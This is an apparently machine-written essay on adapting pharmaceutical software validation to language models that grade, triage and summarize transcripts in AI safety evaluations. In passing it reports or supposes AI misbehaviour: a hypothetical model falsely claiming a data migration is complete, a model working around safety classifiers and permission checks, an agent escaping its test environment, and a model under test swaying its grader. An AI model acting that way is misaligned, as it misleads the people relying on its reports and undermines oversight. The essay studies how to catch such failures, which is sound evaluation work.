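# Validating language models that grade, triage and summarize in AI safety evaluations

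## Pharmaceutical software validation and the language models used in safety evaluations

Computerized-system validation (CSV) is the pharmaceutical industry's practice of producing documented evidence that a computer system does what its intended use requires and keeps doing so. Drug makers apply it to software that controls mixing equipment, stores laboratory results or selects which tablets go into a bottle. AI safety evaluations test whether an AI model can do something dangerous, or tends to. Organizations that run them now use language models for some of the measurement. One model produces an answer, and another classifies the answer as harmful or not. In both settings, people act on software's verdicts without checking most of them. Whether CSV suits language models depends on how closely they resemble the software that drug regulators had in mind.

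### Why drug regulators require validation

A drug factory might use a camera above a packing line to photograph each tablet, software to accept or reject the tablet from its image, and a jet of air to remove the rejects. Scilife, a software vendor, uses a very similar example to explain how European rules may soon treat AI in drug factories.

Suppose a batch holds a million tablets, of which 1,000 are cracked. If the software catches 99 percent of the cracked tablets, ten still end up in bottles. If it also rejects half a percent of the sound ones, the company throws away about 5,000 good tablets. The company will notice that waste because it costs money, but it will probably never hear about the ten cracked tablets. Its only protection against missed cracks is evidence, gathered beforehand, of how often the software misses them.

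The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, gave more general reasons in its *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), which concerns medical devices. Software fails without the warning that some worn machinery gives. Its branching paths can hide a defect until long after release, and a small change in one part of the code can cause a failure in a distant part. Of 3,140 device recalls between 1992 and 1998, the FDA attributed 242 to software failures, and in 192 of those (79 percent) the manufacturer had introduced the defect while changing the software after its first release. The figures are old and come from devices, but they help explain why CSV has to continue for as long as anyone uses a system. Even thorough testing of the original version could not have caught a defect introduced later.

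### The texts and their legal force

People in the industry often speak of "the regulations" as if they were one body of law. They are a mixture:

- *Part 11* (1997) of the eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations, is binding US law, usually cited as 21 CFR Part 11. Anyone who keeps electronic records under FDA rules must validate the systems involved and maintain audit trails, meaning protected, time-stamped records of who or what created or changed data.
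- The section on *Automatic, mechanical, and electronic equipment* in the eCFR (21 CFR 211.68) is also binding. Drug manufacturers must routinely check their computers under a written program.
- The European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011) is guidance on computerized systems. It interprets the binding EU directives on good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules for making medicines consistently and safely. A proposed revision, PIC/S's *Annex 11*, comes partly from the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme and is a draft.
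- The European Commission's *Annex 15* (2015) is guidance too, and describes the stages of testing before a system goes into use.
- ISPE's *GAMP 5 Guide 2nd Edition* (2022) is an industry handbook from the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering. It has no legal force of its own.
- The FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) is nonbinding guidance, issued on February 3, 2026. Computer software assurance (CSA) is the FDA's risk-based approach to the same goal as CSV. The FDA wrote this guidance for the manufacture of medical devices, so a drug maker, let alone an AI evaluator, can only borrow its reasoning.
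- PIC/S's *Annex 22* is a draft on AI in drug manufacturing.

The draft Annex 22 would exclude language models from critical uses. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) was still reconsidering this exclusion around the time of its *Multistakeholder workshop on expert contributions to artificial intelligence guidance development* in the summer of 2026. The text was still a draft on November 17, 2026, according to *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* in the trade newsletter Pharmaceutical Online.

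### The life cycle of one system

Validation of the tablet inspector begins with a written description of its intended use, meaning the specific task, inputs and decision for which the company will test and approve it. For example, the intended use might be to sort white, round, coated tablets of one product on line 3, under the installed lamp, into accept and reject, with no second inspection of accepted tablets. In the draft Annex 22, PIC/S would also have a process expert describe the full range of inputs, common and rare, before acceptance testing starts. If the line will ever handle tablets with a second supplier's slightly glossier coating, the description should include that coating. It should also state that accepted tablets get no second inspection, because the same camera would have an easier task if a human inspector checked those tablets after it.

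The company then works out the consequences of each kind of mistake. For a tablet whose coating delays the release of the drug, a missed crack could change how a patient absorbs the dose, which is more serious than wasting some stock. Under the 2011 Annex 11, the company should base the extent of a system's validation on a justified and documented risk assessment. The FDA's CSA guidance follows the same principle and adds that the burden should be no greater than the risk warrants.

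The requirements come next and restate the intended use as claims that a test could prove false. For example, the system must reject at least 99 percent of tablets with a crack longer than one millimeter, reject at most 0.5 percent of sound ones, and store every image with its verdict. In the draft revision of Annex 11, PIC/S ties each test case to a requirement, and a test that traces back to none does not count toward validation. The European Commission holds that software replacing a manual operation should not reduce quality or increase overall risk. The company therefore has to know how well its human inspectors performed, as PIC/S explains in the draft Annex 22, but it may never have measured this.

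Testing before use falls into three stages, which the European Commission sets out in Annex 15 for equipment and systems in general:

1. During installation qualification (IQ), engineers confirm that the right camera, lamp and software version are in place, and that the instruments are calibrated.
2. During operational qualification (OQ), they test whether the system works as designed, including at its limits. Here that means the fastest belt speed and the dimmest lamp setting that the specification permits.
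3. During performance qualification (PQ), they run it on production material, or on a substitute with proven equivalent behavior, under normal operating conditions. For the tablet line this could be full-size batches with known defective tablets mixed in.

A system can pass the second stage and fail the third. For example, tablets shed dust, so a lens that was clean during a twenty-minute test may be cloudy four hours into a shift.

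The company compares the results with its acceptance criteria, the performance thresholds it fixed before testing. If the system meets them, the responsible people authorize a formal release. If it misses one, staff record a deviation and investigate it. Annex 15 allows managers to give conditional approval to proceed when a documented assessment finds no significant impact on the next activity, and to revise a criterion afterward if they justify the revision scientifically. A team under deadline will usually find a justification, but the written record at least lets an inspector see that the threshold changed, and when.

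After release, the system is in a validated state, meaning that earlier test evidence still applies to the running system. Before any change takes effect, change control requires staff to record it and assess whether retesting is needed. A new lamp and a patch from the camera's vendor both count as changes. For software that an outside firm operates, the draft revision of Annex 11 includes a contract term on how the firm releases new versions and whether the manufacturer can test them first. The FDA advised in 2002 that even a small edit calls for an analysis of the whole system, followed by regression tests, which repeat earlier tests on parts that nobody meant to alter.

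Other changes happen without anyone deciding on them. Lamps dim, and a supplier's coating gets a little darker each year. The company therefore carries out periodic reviews of incidents, deviations, upgrades and performance to confirm that the system is still valid. After the line is scrapped, the company is still responsible for its records. If a patient complains two years later, the company needs the old images and verdicts in readable form, and under Annex 11 it should have checked that it could retrieve them from its archive.

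Real projects are less orderly than this. In *What You Need to Know About GAMP® 5 Guide, 2nd Edition*, Wyn and Clark (2023) stress that the life cycle also fits software built in short, repeated rounds, and they encourage exploratory testing alongside step-by-step scripts. Wyn and Clark, who led the revision of GAMP 5, blame "tick-box approaches" and a misguided fear of inflexible regulators for much wasted effort in their own industry. Their complaint matters to anyone who borrows CSV for another field, because a team can complete all the required documents and still learn very little about the software.

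### One output through an evaluation pipeline

Drug regulators extend validation to testing tools. Under Annex 11, automated testing tools should have documented assessments of their adequacy. The FDA's CSA guidance likewise treats tools that test production software as part of the software that manufacturers must validate. This is the closest parallel to validating a language model used in a safety evaluation. The model under test, whose safety is in question, corresponds to the tablet, and the language model that judges its outputs corresponds to the camera that inspects it.

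An evaluation pipeline runs from test prompts through model outputs, grading and review to a reported safety result. The AI company Anthropic has one that it calls an automated behavioral audit, which has its own section in the company's April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. According to an outside summary, *Automated Behavioral Audit*, the company starts from about 1,150 handwritten scenario descriptions and runs 2,300 sessions, about two per scenario, for each model it tests. In each session an "investigator" model probes the model under test. The investigator can write the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), play the user, invent tool results and rewind the conversation to try another approach. A separate judge model then scores the behavior, and the audit as a whole produces scores on roughly 30 dimensions.

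In a hypothetical session, the investigator plays an office manager and tells the model under test to copy 400 customer records into a new database and confirm that all of them arrived. The simulated database returns an error for 12 records, but the model under test replies that the migration is complete.

The judge model then labels that reply. Evaluators call the judge a grader, an LLM judge or an autograder. It is a language model, with its prompt, rubric (written scoring instructions) and settings, that scores or labels outputs of the model under test. The right label here is a false claim of completion. The grader could miss it, for example because the reply is polite and well organized and the error message appears forty lines earlier. If the grader scores every session on all 30 dimensions, one audit produces 69,000 scores, one of which concerns the false claim.

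Individual scores matter little, but developers base public statements on the totals. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, another 2026 model, Anthropic reported a slight regression on overall misaligned behavior compared with Claude Opus 5, and an improvement over two other models. It also described the model as less likely than previous ones to "falsely claim to have completed tasks". Readers rely on statements like these to compare models on safety. However, a "slight" difference could come from the models or from the grader. If a grader misses more false claims in smoother prose, a model that merely writes better will look more honest.

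Evaluators also use language models when they have more transcripts than their staff can read. A transcript is the full record of a session, including the instructions, the model's messages and what its tools returned. A triage scanner is a language model that reads transcripts and flags some for human review, so it determines which evidence people see. Suppose a scanner reads the migration session along with several thousand others and flags 300. If the migration session is among them, a reviewer will see the 12 missing records and may correct the grader's label; otherwise, the label stands without further review.

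The same need arises after release. Anthropic's monitoring of its internal use of Mythos 5.1 caught rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous content, or broken permission checks. A person or an automated system had to pick those cases out of a large volume of ordinary work.

The third use, summarizing, comes last in an evaluation. A summarizer is a language model that condenses transcripts, scores or reviewers' notes into an account of what the evaluation found. The people who decide whether to release a model, or which safeguards to add, may read only that account. For the migration session, the summarizer might write that the model "completed most of the task", which is accurate but omits the part that mattered. Language models can also comment on a finished assessment. One that Anthropic published in June 2026 has a section titled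 "Claude's review of this assessment".

| Role | What it takes in | What it produces | What rests on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader | One output or transcript, with a rubric | A score or label | Reported rates and comparisons between models |
| Triage scanner | All transcripts | A short list for people | Which transcripts anyone reads |
| Summarizer | Transcripts, scores or notes | An account of the findings | What decision-makers believe happened |

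One program can grade, triage and summarize, but these would still count as three intended uses under computer system validation (CSV). Testing how well a model grades doesn't directly show what it leaves out of a summary. The investigator in Anthropic's audit is another instrument, and it determines which situations the model under test is put in. A weak investigator can therefore make a model look safe before any grading starts.

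### Why people cannot read everything

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI models, collected 6,390 transcripts for its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, many of them as long as a novel. They recorded agents, meaning models that act through software tools, attempting 71 hacking exercises. The agents were built on nine different models, and each model made an average of ten attempts per exercise.

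Even if the average transcript ran to only 30 pages and a reader needed only two minutes a page, each transcript would take an hour to read. Reading all of them once would take one person more than three years of full-time work, and by then the nine models would be long out of date. The exercises also covered only one area of risk.

The institute explains why it reads agents' attempts as well as counting how many succeed. One agent refused to comply in 10 percent of its attempts, and those refusals would have looked like inability in a count of successes. Another triggered its provider's detector for policy violations in 30 percent of attempts. A low score for either agent would have been weak evidence of how well it could hack if it, or its provider, stopped refusing.

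Reading a random sample is a better alternative, and it works for common behavior. A few hundred transcripts are plenty to find something that happens in one attempt out of ten. Sampling works less well for rare behavior. Suppose 20 of the 6,390 transcripts contained a serious incident, such as an agent breaking out of its test environment. A random sample of 300 would include about one of them on average, and there is a 38 percent chance that it would include none. A triage scanner that catches 80 percent of such incidents would flag 16 of the 20 for a person to read, provided that it did not also raise too many false alarms for that person to review. This is the main reason to use language models here, but an evaluator who has not measured the scanner's catch rate does not know whether it finds more incidents than the random sample would.

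### What evaluators already expect of their graders

Governments have begun to write down expectations for automated evaluations. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links public bodies in ten jurisdictions, including the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union and Japan. The network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* describes automated evaluations as ones in which grading happens automatically, "often by an LLM", and advises outside evaluators on running them.

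Several parts of that advice would be familiar to a validation engineer. Evaluators should decide explicitly, as part of the design, whether to automate grading, and consider whether automation would distort what they want to measure. They should validate automated scoring against human judgments on a representative sample, which is similar to performance qualification. They should check the grader for bias and calibration, and use the same rubric and grader for every model they compare. When they refine a rubric, they should document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results.

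The network's advice is narrower than its title suggests. It deals mainly with capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do. It sets aside propensity evaluations, which measure how a model tends to behave, and leaves most of the special problems of testing agents to other publications. Anthropic's audit, the most detailed example above, is largely a test of propensity and so falls outside the advice, but the recommendation about human judgments doesn't depend on which kind of evaluation is being run.

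The network's document is also advice about method, whereas a CSV-style validation would be a file on one particular grader, with its intended use, risk assessment, requirements, test results, release decision and history of changes. In *Risk-Based Validation of Software, Automation and Artificial intelligence in Pharmaceuticals*, Sonawane and Baviskar sketch how such a file might differ for AI. In their scheme, operational qualification checks the algorithm against benchmarks, performance qualification has to show that the model can handle real-world data, and change control extends to retraining. The main difficulty, they say, is that outputs can vary even when inputs are similar, while traditional tests assume that they do not.

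The acceptance criterion, a threshold set in advance, is the one entry in such a file with no counterpart in ordinary research reporting. An evaluator may report that a grader agreed with human reviewers on 90 percent of a sample. Without a threshold, a reader cannot tell whether the evaluator would have rejected the grader at 85 percent or just reported the lower figure.

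## What the word "validated" claims

An acceptance criterion is useful only if readers know what the grader had to be good at, and they can rarely learn that from the word "validated". Pharmaceutical engineers, laboratory chemists, AI evaluators and machine-learning developers use the word, or a related one, to mean different things.

A hypothetical grader reads chatbots' answers to questions about toxic chemicals and labels each one harmful or harmless. The only rule in its rubric is that an answer is harmful if it gives step-by-step instructions. The evaluator then publishes the share of harmful answers for each chatbot.

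### Software validation

Software validation here means computer system validation (CSV), which requires the grader to be fit for its intended use and to stay in a validated state. The FDA's 2026 guidance on computer software assurance describes that condition as a "state of control" throughout the software's life.

Suppose the chemistry grader's intended use is to apply the rubric to English answers from one test set, and the acceptance criterion is 95 percent agreement with human readers who apply the same rubric. The evaluator tries it on 400 answers and it matches the readers on 392, or 98 percent, so it passes. The evaluator records the model version, prompt and settings, and puts every later change through change control. This validation is sound for that intended use.

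### Analytical method validation

Drug laboratories also validate the procedures they use to measure what is in a product. The current standard, EMA's *ICH Q2(R2) Guideline on validation of analytical procedures* (2023), took effect in the European Union in June 2024. It comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which aligns technical requirements across drug regulators. The stated aim, to show that a procedure is "fit for the intended purpose", is worded much like that of software validation, but the evidence consists mostly of measurements on samples whose true content the laboratory already knows. It covers five main characteristics.

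| Characteristic | In a laboratory | For the chemistry grader |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Results lie close to an accepted true or reference value | Labels match trusted human labels |
| Precision | Repeated measurements of one sample lie close together | One answer gets the same label on every run |
| Specificity | Other substances in the sample do not disturb the result | A polite tone or a disclaimer does not change the label |
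| Range | Accuracy and precision hold from the lowest to the highest result the laboratory reports | Labels are as reliable for borderline answers as for blatant ones |
| Robustness | Deliberate changes to a setting, such as a flow rate, leave the result intact | Rewording the prompt leaves the labels intact |

"Specificity" has different meanings in different fields, which can confuse people who move between them. In medical testing and machine learning, it usually means the share of non-cases that a test does not flag. An evaluator who reports a grader's specificity as 96 percent is using that sense, which has no direct counterpart in the table.

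Laboratories don't need all five for every job. Under the ICH guideline, a test of a substance's identity normally needs evidence of specificity alone. A test of whether an impurity exceeds a limit also needs a detection limit, the smallest amount the procedure can reliably detect. Measuring how much of the drug a tablet contains requires evidence of specificity, accuracy, precision and range. A grader with two labels resembles a limit test, but an evaluator who adds up the labels and publishes a rate is reporting a quantity, and so needs evidence of the rate's accuracy and precision too.

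Some of the laboratory's experiments can be used on graders almost unchanged. In a spiking study, chemists add a known amount of a substance to a sample and check how much of it the procedure finds. An evaluator could paste working instructions for making a poison into a long, harmless answer and check whether the grader flags them. For identity tests, chemists also test materials closely related to the target to confirm that they do not give a positive result. For a grader, the related material could be instructions for cleaning up a spill of the same chemical.

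The chemistry grader would label the cleanup instructions harmful because they come in steps. Whether this counts as an error depends on where the reference labels come from. If they come from human readers who applied the same rubric, it would not count as an error, because those readers would label the instructions harmful too.

### Construct validity

A score has construct validity if it measures the concept it is named after. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to define that concept precisely and in advance, state what they have excluded, and use the definition to justify their choice of tasks and metrics.

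Suppose chemists reread the 400 answers without the rubric and judge that 100 of them would really help someone make a poison. The rubric marks 120 answers as harmful, but only 60 of those are among the chemists' 100. The other 60 are cleanup instructions, or recipes too vague or too wrong to work. The 40 dangerous answers that the rubric misses explain the method in ordinary paragraphs. So even a grader that followed the rubric perfectly would miss 40 percent of the dangerous answers, and half of its flags would be false. The 98 percent agreement from the software validation doesn't reflect either kind of error.

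Comparisons between models suffer as well. A developer could lower its reported rate of harmful answers by training its chatbot to write in paragraphs.

The network warns that once evaluators decide to automate grading, they tend to favor things a machine can score easily over the thing they care about. For example, a machine can easily check whether an answer contains numbered steps. Drug laboratories mostly avoid this problem because they usually measure a known molecule, but harm, deception and "misaligned behavior" have no comparable physical definition. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, described consistent practices for the validity of AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

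### The validation set

Machine-learning developers commonly divide their data into three parts. They train a model on the first, use the second to choose among candidate versions, and test the chosen version on the third. Many call the second part the validation set. Because developers use this set to build the model, a good score on it is weak evidence that the finished model works.

Suppose an evaluator writes 20 versions of a grader's prompt, tries each on the same 200 labeled answers and keeps the best. Suppose also that every version would agree with human readers 85 percent of the time in the long run. If their errors were independent, luck alone would raise the winner's score to just under 90 percent on average. Real prompts tend to misgrade the same answers, which shrinks the effect. An evaluator who required 88 percent agreement would probably approve a grader whose long-run rate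 is only 85 percent.

The remedy is to report the score on answers that were not used to make the choice. As a starting point, the network suggests using 70 to 80 percent of the items for tuning and keeping the rest for the final evaluation.

Regulators' vocabulary adds to the confusion. In a footnote to its draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), the FDA acknowledges that some AI developers use "validation" to mean tuning, but it does not use the word that way itself. In the ICH guideline, a "validation set" means nearly the opposite, independent samples kept for the final test. A claim that a grader "scored 93 percent on the validation set" could therefore refer to the independent test results a regulator wants or to results on tuning data, which a regulator would reject.

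### Credibility for a context of use

The same FDA draft, which deals with AI that produces evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs, mostly avoids the word "validation" for the models themselves. It uses "credibility", meaning trust in a model's performance for a particular context of use, built up by collecting evidence. The context of use is the model's specific role and scope in answering a question. The FDA proposes seven steps, here applied to the chemistry grader:

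1. Define the question of interest. For example: does the new chatbot give dangerous chemical help more often than the old one?
2. Define the context of use. The grader labels every answer, and nobody checks its labels.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish credibility, including the test data, performance measures and acceptance criteria.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
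7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this context of use.

Model risk in step 3 combines ratings of model influence, which is the weight of the model's output relative to other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how bad a wrong decision would be. The FDA gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, an AI model's output alone determines which trial participants can go home after taking a drug that sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction. Influence and consequence are both high, so the risk is high. In the second, a model uses images to check whether vials contain the right volume of an injectable drug. A wrong volume would still be serious, but the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from every batch, so influence is low and the overall risk is medium.

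This gives an evaluator an option that a plain pass or fail does not. If the evidence is too weak at step 7, the evaluator can reduce the grader's influence by adding other evidence, such as chemists' readings of a random sample. The evaluator can also test more rigorously, add controls, change the modeling approach, or narrow or reject the grader's use.

The chemistry grader would probably run into trouble at step 4, where the FDA recommends describing the reference method behind the test data and how well that method performs. The question is about dangerous help, but the reference labels come from people who were looking for numbered steps. A careful reviewer would notice the mismatch, but following the FDA's seven steps doesn't guarantee a careful review.

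The FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still lists the framework as a draft. In July, *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported that the FDA's drug center had added a supplemental guidance on computer software assurance for AI-based systems to its plans for 2026. The guidance would cover drug manufacturing and clinical investigations, which is closer to this subject than the existing guidance for medical-device makers, but the center doesn't have to issue everything on its list. The timing is uncertain. The commissioner, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer have left, though the acting commissioner says that AI remains a top priority (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*).

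### The case for transfer, premise by premise

The argument for bringing pharmaceutical validation into AI evaluation has four premises: graders' verdicts inform safety decisions, instruments used in such decisions need evidence that they are fit for that use, the pharmaceutical industry's methods supply that evidence, and evaluators can apply those methods to a language model.

The first premise is true of some graders. Developers base public claims about their models' safety on these graders' totals, as the Anthropic audit showed. Other graders only help an engineer decide which bug to look at next. The FDA makes a similar distinction in its credibility draft, which excludes AI used for internal efficiency where it does not affect patients, drug quality or the reliability of study results.

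Few people would reject the second premise outright, but an evaluator can check each of the instrument's outputs instead of testing the instrument. An evaluator who rereads every transcript needs little evidence about the grader. Rereading is impractical for thousands of long transcripts, but for 50 short answers it may take less work than a validation and be more convincing.

The third premise is weaker than people in the industry tend to assume. Regulators require all drug manufacturers to validate, so there are no unvalidated factories to compare them with. The case for validation rests on reasoning and on episodes such as the device recalls that the FDA traced to software changes. Some parts of validation are also stronger than others. Running a procedure on samples with known answers measures its error directly, whereas the value of a signed approval page depends on what the signer read.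 The industry's methods also do not by themselves establish construct validity. The chemistry grader passed because its intended use was "apply this rubric". If the evaluator had written "find answers that would help someone make a poison", the same procedures would have required different reference labels, and the grader would have failed.

For the fourth premise, the most useful critic is Brian Drapeau, a consultant to drug manufacturers. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, goes through the draft Annex 22 and finds four controls that are hard to apply to a large language model:

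- Manufacturers must show that test data played no part in training, but they cannot inspect the training data of a model they bought.
- They must record which features led to a result, but a language model's explanation of its answer is just more output and may not describe the computation behind it.
- They must set a confidence threshold below which the system returns "undecided", but a language model can give a false statement a high probability.
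- They must keep the model under change control, but a vendor may alter it on its own schedule.

These problems affect graders to different degrees. Evaluators can often solve the first by using transcripts from a chatbot that did not exist when the grader was trained, since these cannot have been in its training data, but they have to keep the labeled set private afterward. The second matters less if evaluators rely on measured error rates and treat the grader's explanations as hints for human readers. For the third, evaluators can ignore the grader's stated confidence until tests on labeled answers show that it tracks correctness. The fourth is the hardest, and it calls into question whether a grader can be in a validated state at all.

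### Continuity between the tested and the running system

Drapeau argues that a validated state is a claim of continuity between the system that was tested and the system in use. Last month's test results are evidence about today's verdicts only if the two systems are sufficiently connected. Change control is meant to detect when they no longer are.

On this account, a system with random outputs can still be validated. The industry already validates biological assays whose results vary, and it relies on people, who vary more. In both cases it works out how much variation to expect, sets limits and watches for departures from them. Language models are difficult to validate because they combine random outputs with unknown training data, unreliable confidence signals, poor explanations and changes that the user may not be able to see.

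Drapeau proposes qualifying a specific person to use a specific system, at a specific version, for a specific use case, instead of asking whether the model alone is validated. If any of the four changes, the organization has to reassess the qualification. He takes the idea from the aseptic process simulation, in which a factory fills containers with a growth medium instead of the drug while operators carry out their normal interventions. The room, the process and the people pass or fail together, so poor technique can fail the test even in a good room.

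For triage, it seems right to test the scanner and reviewer together, because a scanner that flags 300 transcripts is useful only if the reviewer recognizes the serious ones. Drapeau suggests measuring whether reviewers detect particular known failures, such as a fabricated reference or a materially altered fact, under realistic time pressure. An AI evaluation could include planted transcripts in which the scanner's note is fluent but wrong. The FDA likewise recommends evaluating the human-AI team when a person is part of the context of use. It has since published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, and RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* calls the approach under discussion "competency-based", which sounds similar to Drapeau's idea.

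The proposal fits bulk grading less well. An audit like Anthropic's could produce 69,000 scores, most of which nobody reads, so there is no reviewer to qualify for each verdict. The nearest equivalent is the analyst who interprets the totals, but that analyst cannot see individual errors. Validation therefore has to depend almost entirely on evidence about the grader.

Qualifying each combination separately also takes a lot of work. Four reviewers, two scanners and three use cases make 24 qualifications. If each scanner gets a new version every two months, that comes to 144 a year. An organization would have to decide which changes need a full retest, which again requires judging how much continuity is enough. Drapeau's firm advises manufacturers on qualifying their workforces, so he has a commercial interest in the answer, but the argument doesn't depend on that interest.

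Drapeau concedes that two problems would remain under his proposal. People tend to trust automated output, and a polished result gives a reviewer few clues that it is wrong. Whoever signs also remains responsible. He cites an April 2026 FDA warning letter in which the agency criticized a manufacturer for using AI-generated specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality unit.

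### Paperwork and false assurance

One objection to validation is that it would have evaluators filling in forms instead of testing. Wyn and Clark's complaint about tick-box approaches shows that the drug industry's own experts recognize this danger. AI evaluators also have less time than drug makers. If a validation file takes three months to complete, the vendor may already have withdrawn the grader it describes.

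The FDA wrote its guidance on computer software assurance partly in response to this kind of complaint. Device manufacturers had asked for clearer expectations and a more iterative approach because software changes quickly. The FDA now encourages them to match their effort to the risk, use unscripted testing and continuous monitoring, and rely where appropriate on validation work that a developer or cloud provider has already done. It lists AI and machine-learning tools among the software this approach can cover. An evaluator who followed the guidance could keep a one-page record for a low-stakes grader and spend the rest of the time trying to make the grader fail.

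This is a good reply to the worry about burden, but it doesn't address the worry about false assurance, which has little to do with the file's length. Whether the chemistry grader's file is one page or 200, a reader who sees "validated" may stop wondering whether numbered steps are a sensible measure of harm. A poor grader can do more damage when it looks officially approved than when everyone distrusts it.

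The best protection is probably to stop using "validated" on its own and to state what was and wasn't tested. For example, a report could include the sentence "Version 3 of this grader agreed with rubric readers on 98 percent of 400 English answers, but nobody has compared the rubric with chemists' judgments of danger." This is clumsy, but readers can see what they can rely on.

### Office software or laboratory assay

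How an evaluator should test a grader depends on whether the grader is more like office software or a laboratory assay. Office software, such as a system that files inspection records, either stores a record correctly or has a bug. If it passes a well-chosen test today, it will usually pass the same test tomorrow, and when engineers fix a bug, it tends to stay fixed. An assay always has some error, so laboratory staff want to know the error's size and direction, and the conditions under which it grows.

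A grading system contains both ordinary software and a model's judgment. The software sends answers to the model and stores its labels. If this code looks for the word "harmful" in the model's reply, it will count "not harmful" as harmful, but a single scripted test would expose the mistake. The model's judgment behaves like an assay, since no single answer can show that the model judges well. A team that validates the whole system as office software will test the code thoroughly and hardly test the judgment.

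The part of the EMA document closest to model grading is its treatment of multivariate procedures, in which a statistical model turns many inputs, such as the wavelengths of a spectrum, into one result. Laboratories validate these procedures on independent samples already measured by a reference procedure, which should perform at least as well as the new one is expected to. For a grader, the reference is usually a group of human readers. If they are tired or disagree, the evaluator can't tell whether a mismatch is the grader's error or theirs, which makes the grader's accuracy harder to estimate.

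Treating the grader as an assay also suggests checking its performance regularly, which office software rarely needs. Laboratories build such a check, called a system suitability test, into their procedures. An evaluator could mix 50 answers with known labels into every run and discard the run if the grader gets seven or more wrong. This takes little effort and tests the system as it is running that day. A grader that is right 95 percent of the time would fail by chance in about one run in 85, while one that had slipped to 80 percent would fail about nine runs in ten.

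The comparison with an assay has limits. Chemists can sometimes skip an experiment because the physics of the instrument guarantees the result, but nobody understands language models well enough to do that. Concentrations also lie on a line, so a laboratory that has tested five of them can infer a good deal about those in between. Texts have no such order, so we can infer little about how a grader will perform on answers in verse from its good performance on short and long answers. The model under test also writes every word that the grader sees, so it can influence its grade in a way that a tablet can't influence an assay.

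## Intended use and the rigor each role needs

A company could use the same grader, with the same error rate, to rank experimental prototypes and to decide whether to release a model. A mistake in the ranking might waste a few days of research, while a mistake about the release could expose the public to an unsafe model. The FDA's guidance on computer software assurance (CSA) has a procedure for distinguishing such cases, and most of it applies to graders with little change.

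### The FDA's risk test

The FDA applies the test to each function of a program separately, because one program can have several intended uses. In its spreadsheet example, the vendor's own checks and a normal installation may be enough if staff only enter the times and temperatures of a curing process. If they add a formula that calculates whether the process is performing well, the formula may need its own validation.

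For each function, the manufacturer does four things:

1. It identifies the intended use, and whether the function is directly part of production or quality management, supports them, or has nothing to do with them. Email and accounting software belong to the last group and need no validation.
2. It lists the reasonably foreseeable failures, including unlikely ones. A power cut may never happen in a given year, but anyone can foresee one over the life of a factory.
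3. It asks whether any of these failures could cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety. If so, the function has a "high process risk".
4. It matches the testing and the records to the answer.

Two of the FDA's examples show how step 3 works. In the first, software orders manufacturing materials and delivers them to the production line, where a qualified person checks them before use. The software could deliver the wrong material, but the person should reject it, so the risk is not high. In the second, the software orders and delivers materials in the same way but also checks them itself, and no qualified person looks at them before use. The wrong material could then end up in a medical device, so the risk is high.

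For high-risk functions, the FDA suggests scripted tests, which have written steps and expected results, possibly combined with unscripted tests. For other functions, a tester can often just explore the software and try to break it. The FDA does not insist on this division, and it would be a mistake to insist on it for graders, because someone trying to fool a grader may find weaknesses that nobody thought to put in a script.

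Every record should state the intended use, the result of the risk analysis, any problems found, the conclusion, and who did the work and when. High-risk functions also need a detailed test report with a result for each test case. The FDA's sample record for a low-risk spreadsheet takes less than a page. It notes that the tester typed text into a number field and got an error, so the company restricted the field and tested again.

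### Four uses of a language model

In the restocking examples, the risk depends on whether someone would catch a mistake before it caused harm. Four common uses of language models in safety evaluations differ in the same way.

| Use | Harmful error | Who could catch it in time | Process risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader whose scores decide release without review | Missing dangerous outputs | Nobody | High |
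| Grader that compares research prototypes | Erring more on one prototype than another | Researchers who reread outputs or repeat the experiment | Not high |
| Triage scanner | Missing serious incidents | Nobody, if people read only flagged transcripts | High |
| Summarizer for a safety committee | Omitting or softening a serious finding | A committee member who reads the underlying material | High, unless someone does |

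Suppose a company will release a model if the grader labels fewer than 1 percent of 10,000 test answers dangerous, and 150 of the answers (1.5 percent) actually are. A grader that detects 60 percent of these and raises no false alarms will label 90 answers dangerous, or 0.9 percent, and the model will pass. False alarms would have delayed the release, which is expensive but much less dangerous. The company therefore needs to measure what share of known dangerous answers the grader detects, separately for each kind of danger, and set an acceptance criterion for that share. It also needs scripted tests of the code that counts the labels and applies the 1 percent rule.

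Overall agreement with human reviewers is poor evidence for this use. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes an automated check on new versions of an application built on a language model. The check passed 40 of 60 test cases and failed 20. Two people reviewed the same cases without knowing its verdicts. The first agreed with the check on 67 percent of cases and the second on 63 percent. When most cases pass, even unrelated judges will often agree by chance. After a correction for this, the second reviewer's agreement with the check was zero. The published figures imply that this reviewer rejected 10 percent of the cases that the check had passed and 10 percent of those that it had failed. The two reviewers did not agree very well with each other either, so the check was not necessarily at fault. Even so, results like these could not justify releasing new versions without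 human review.

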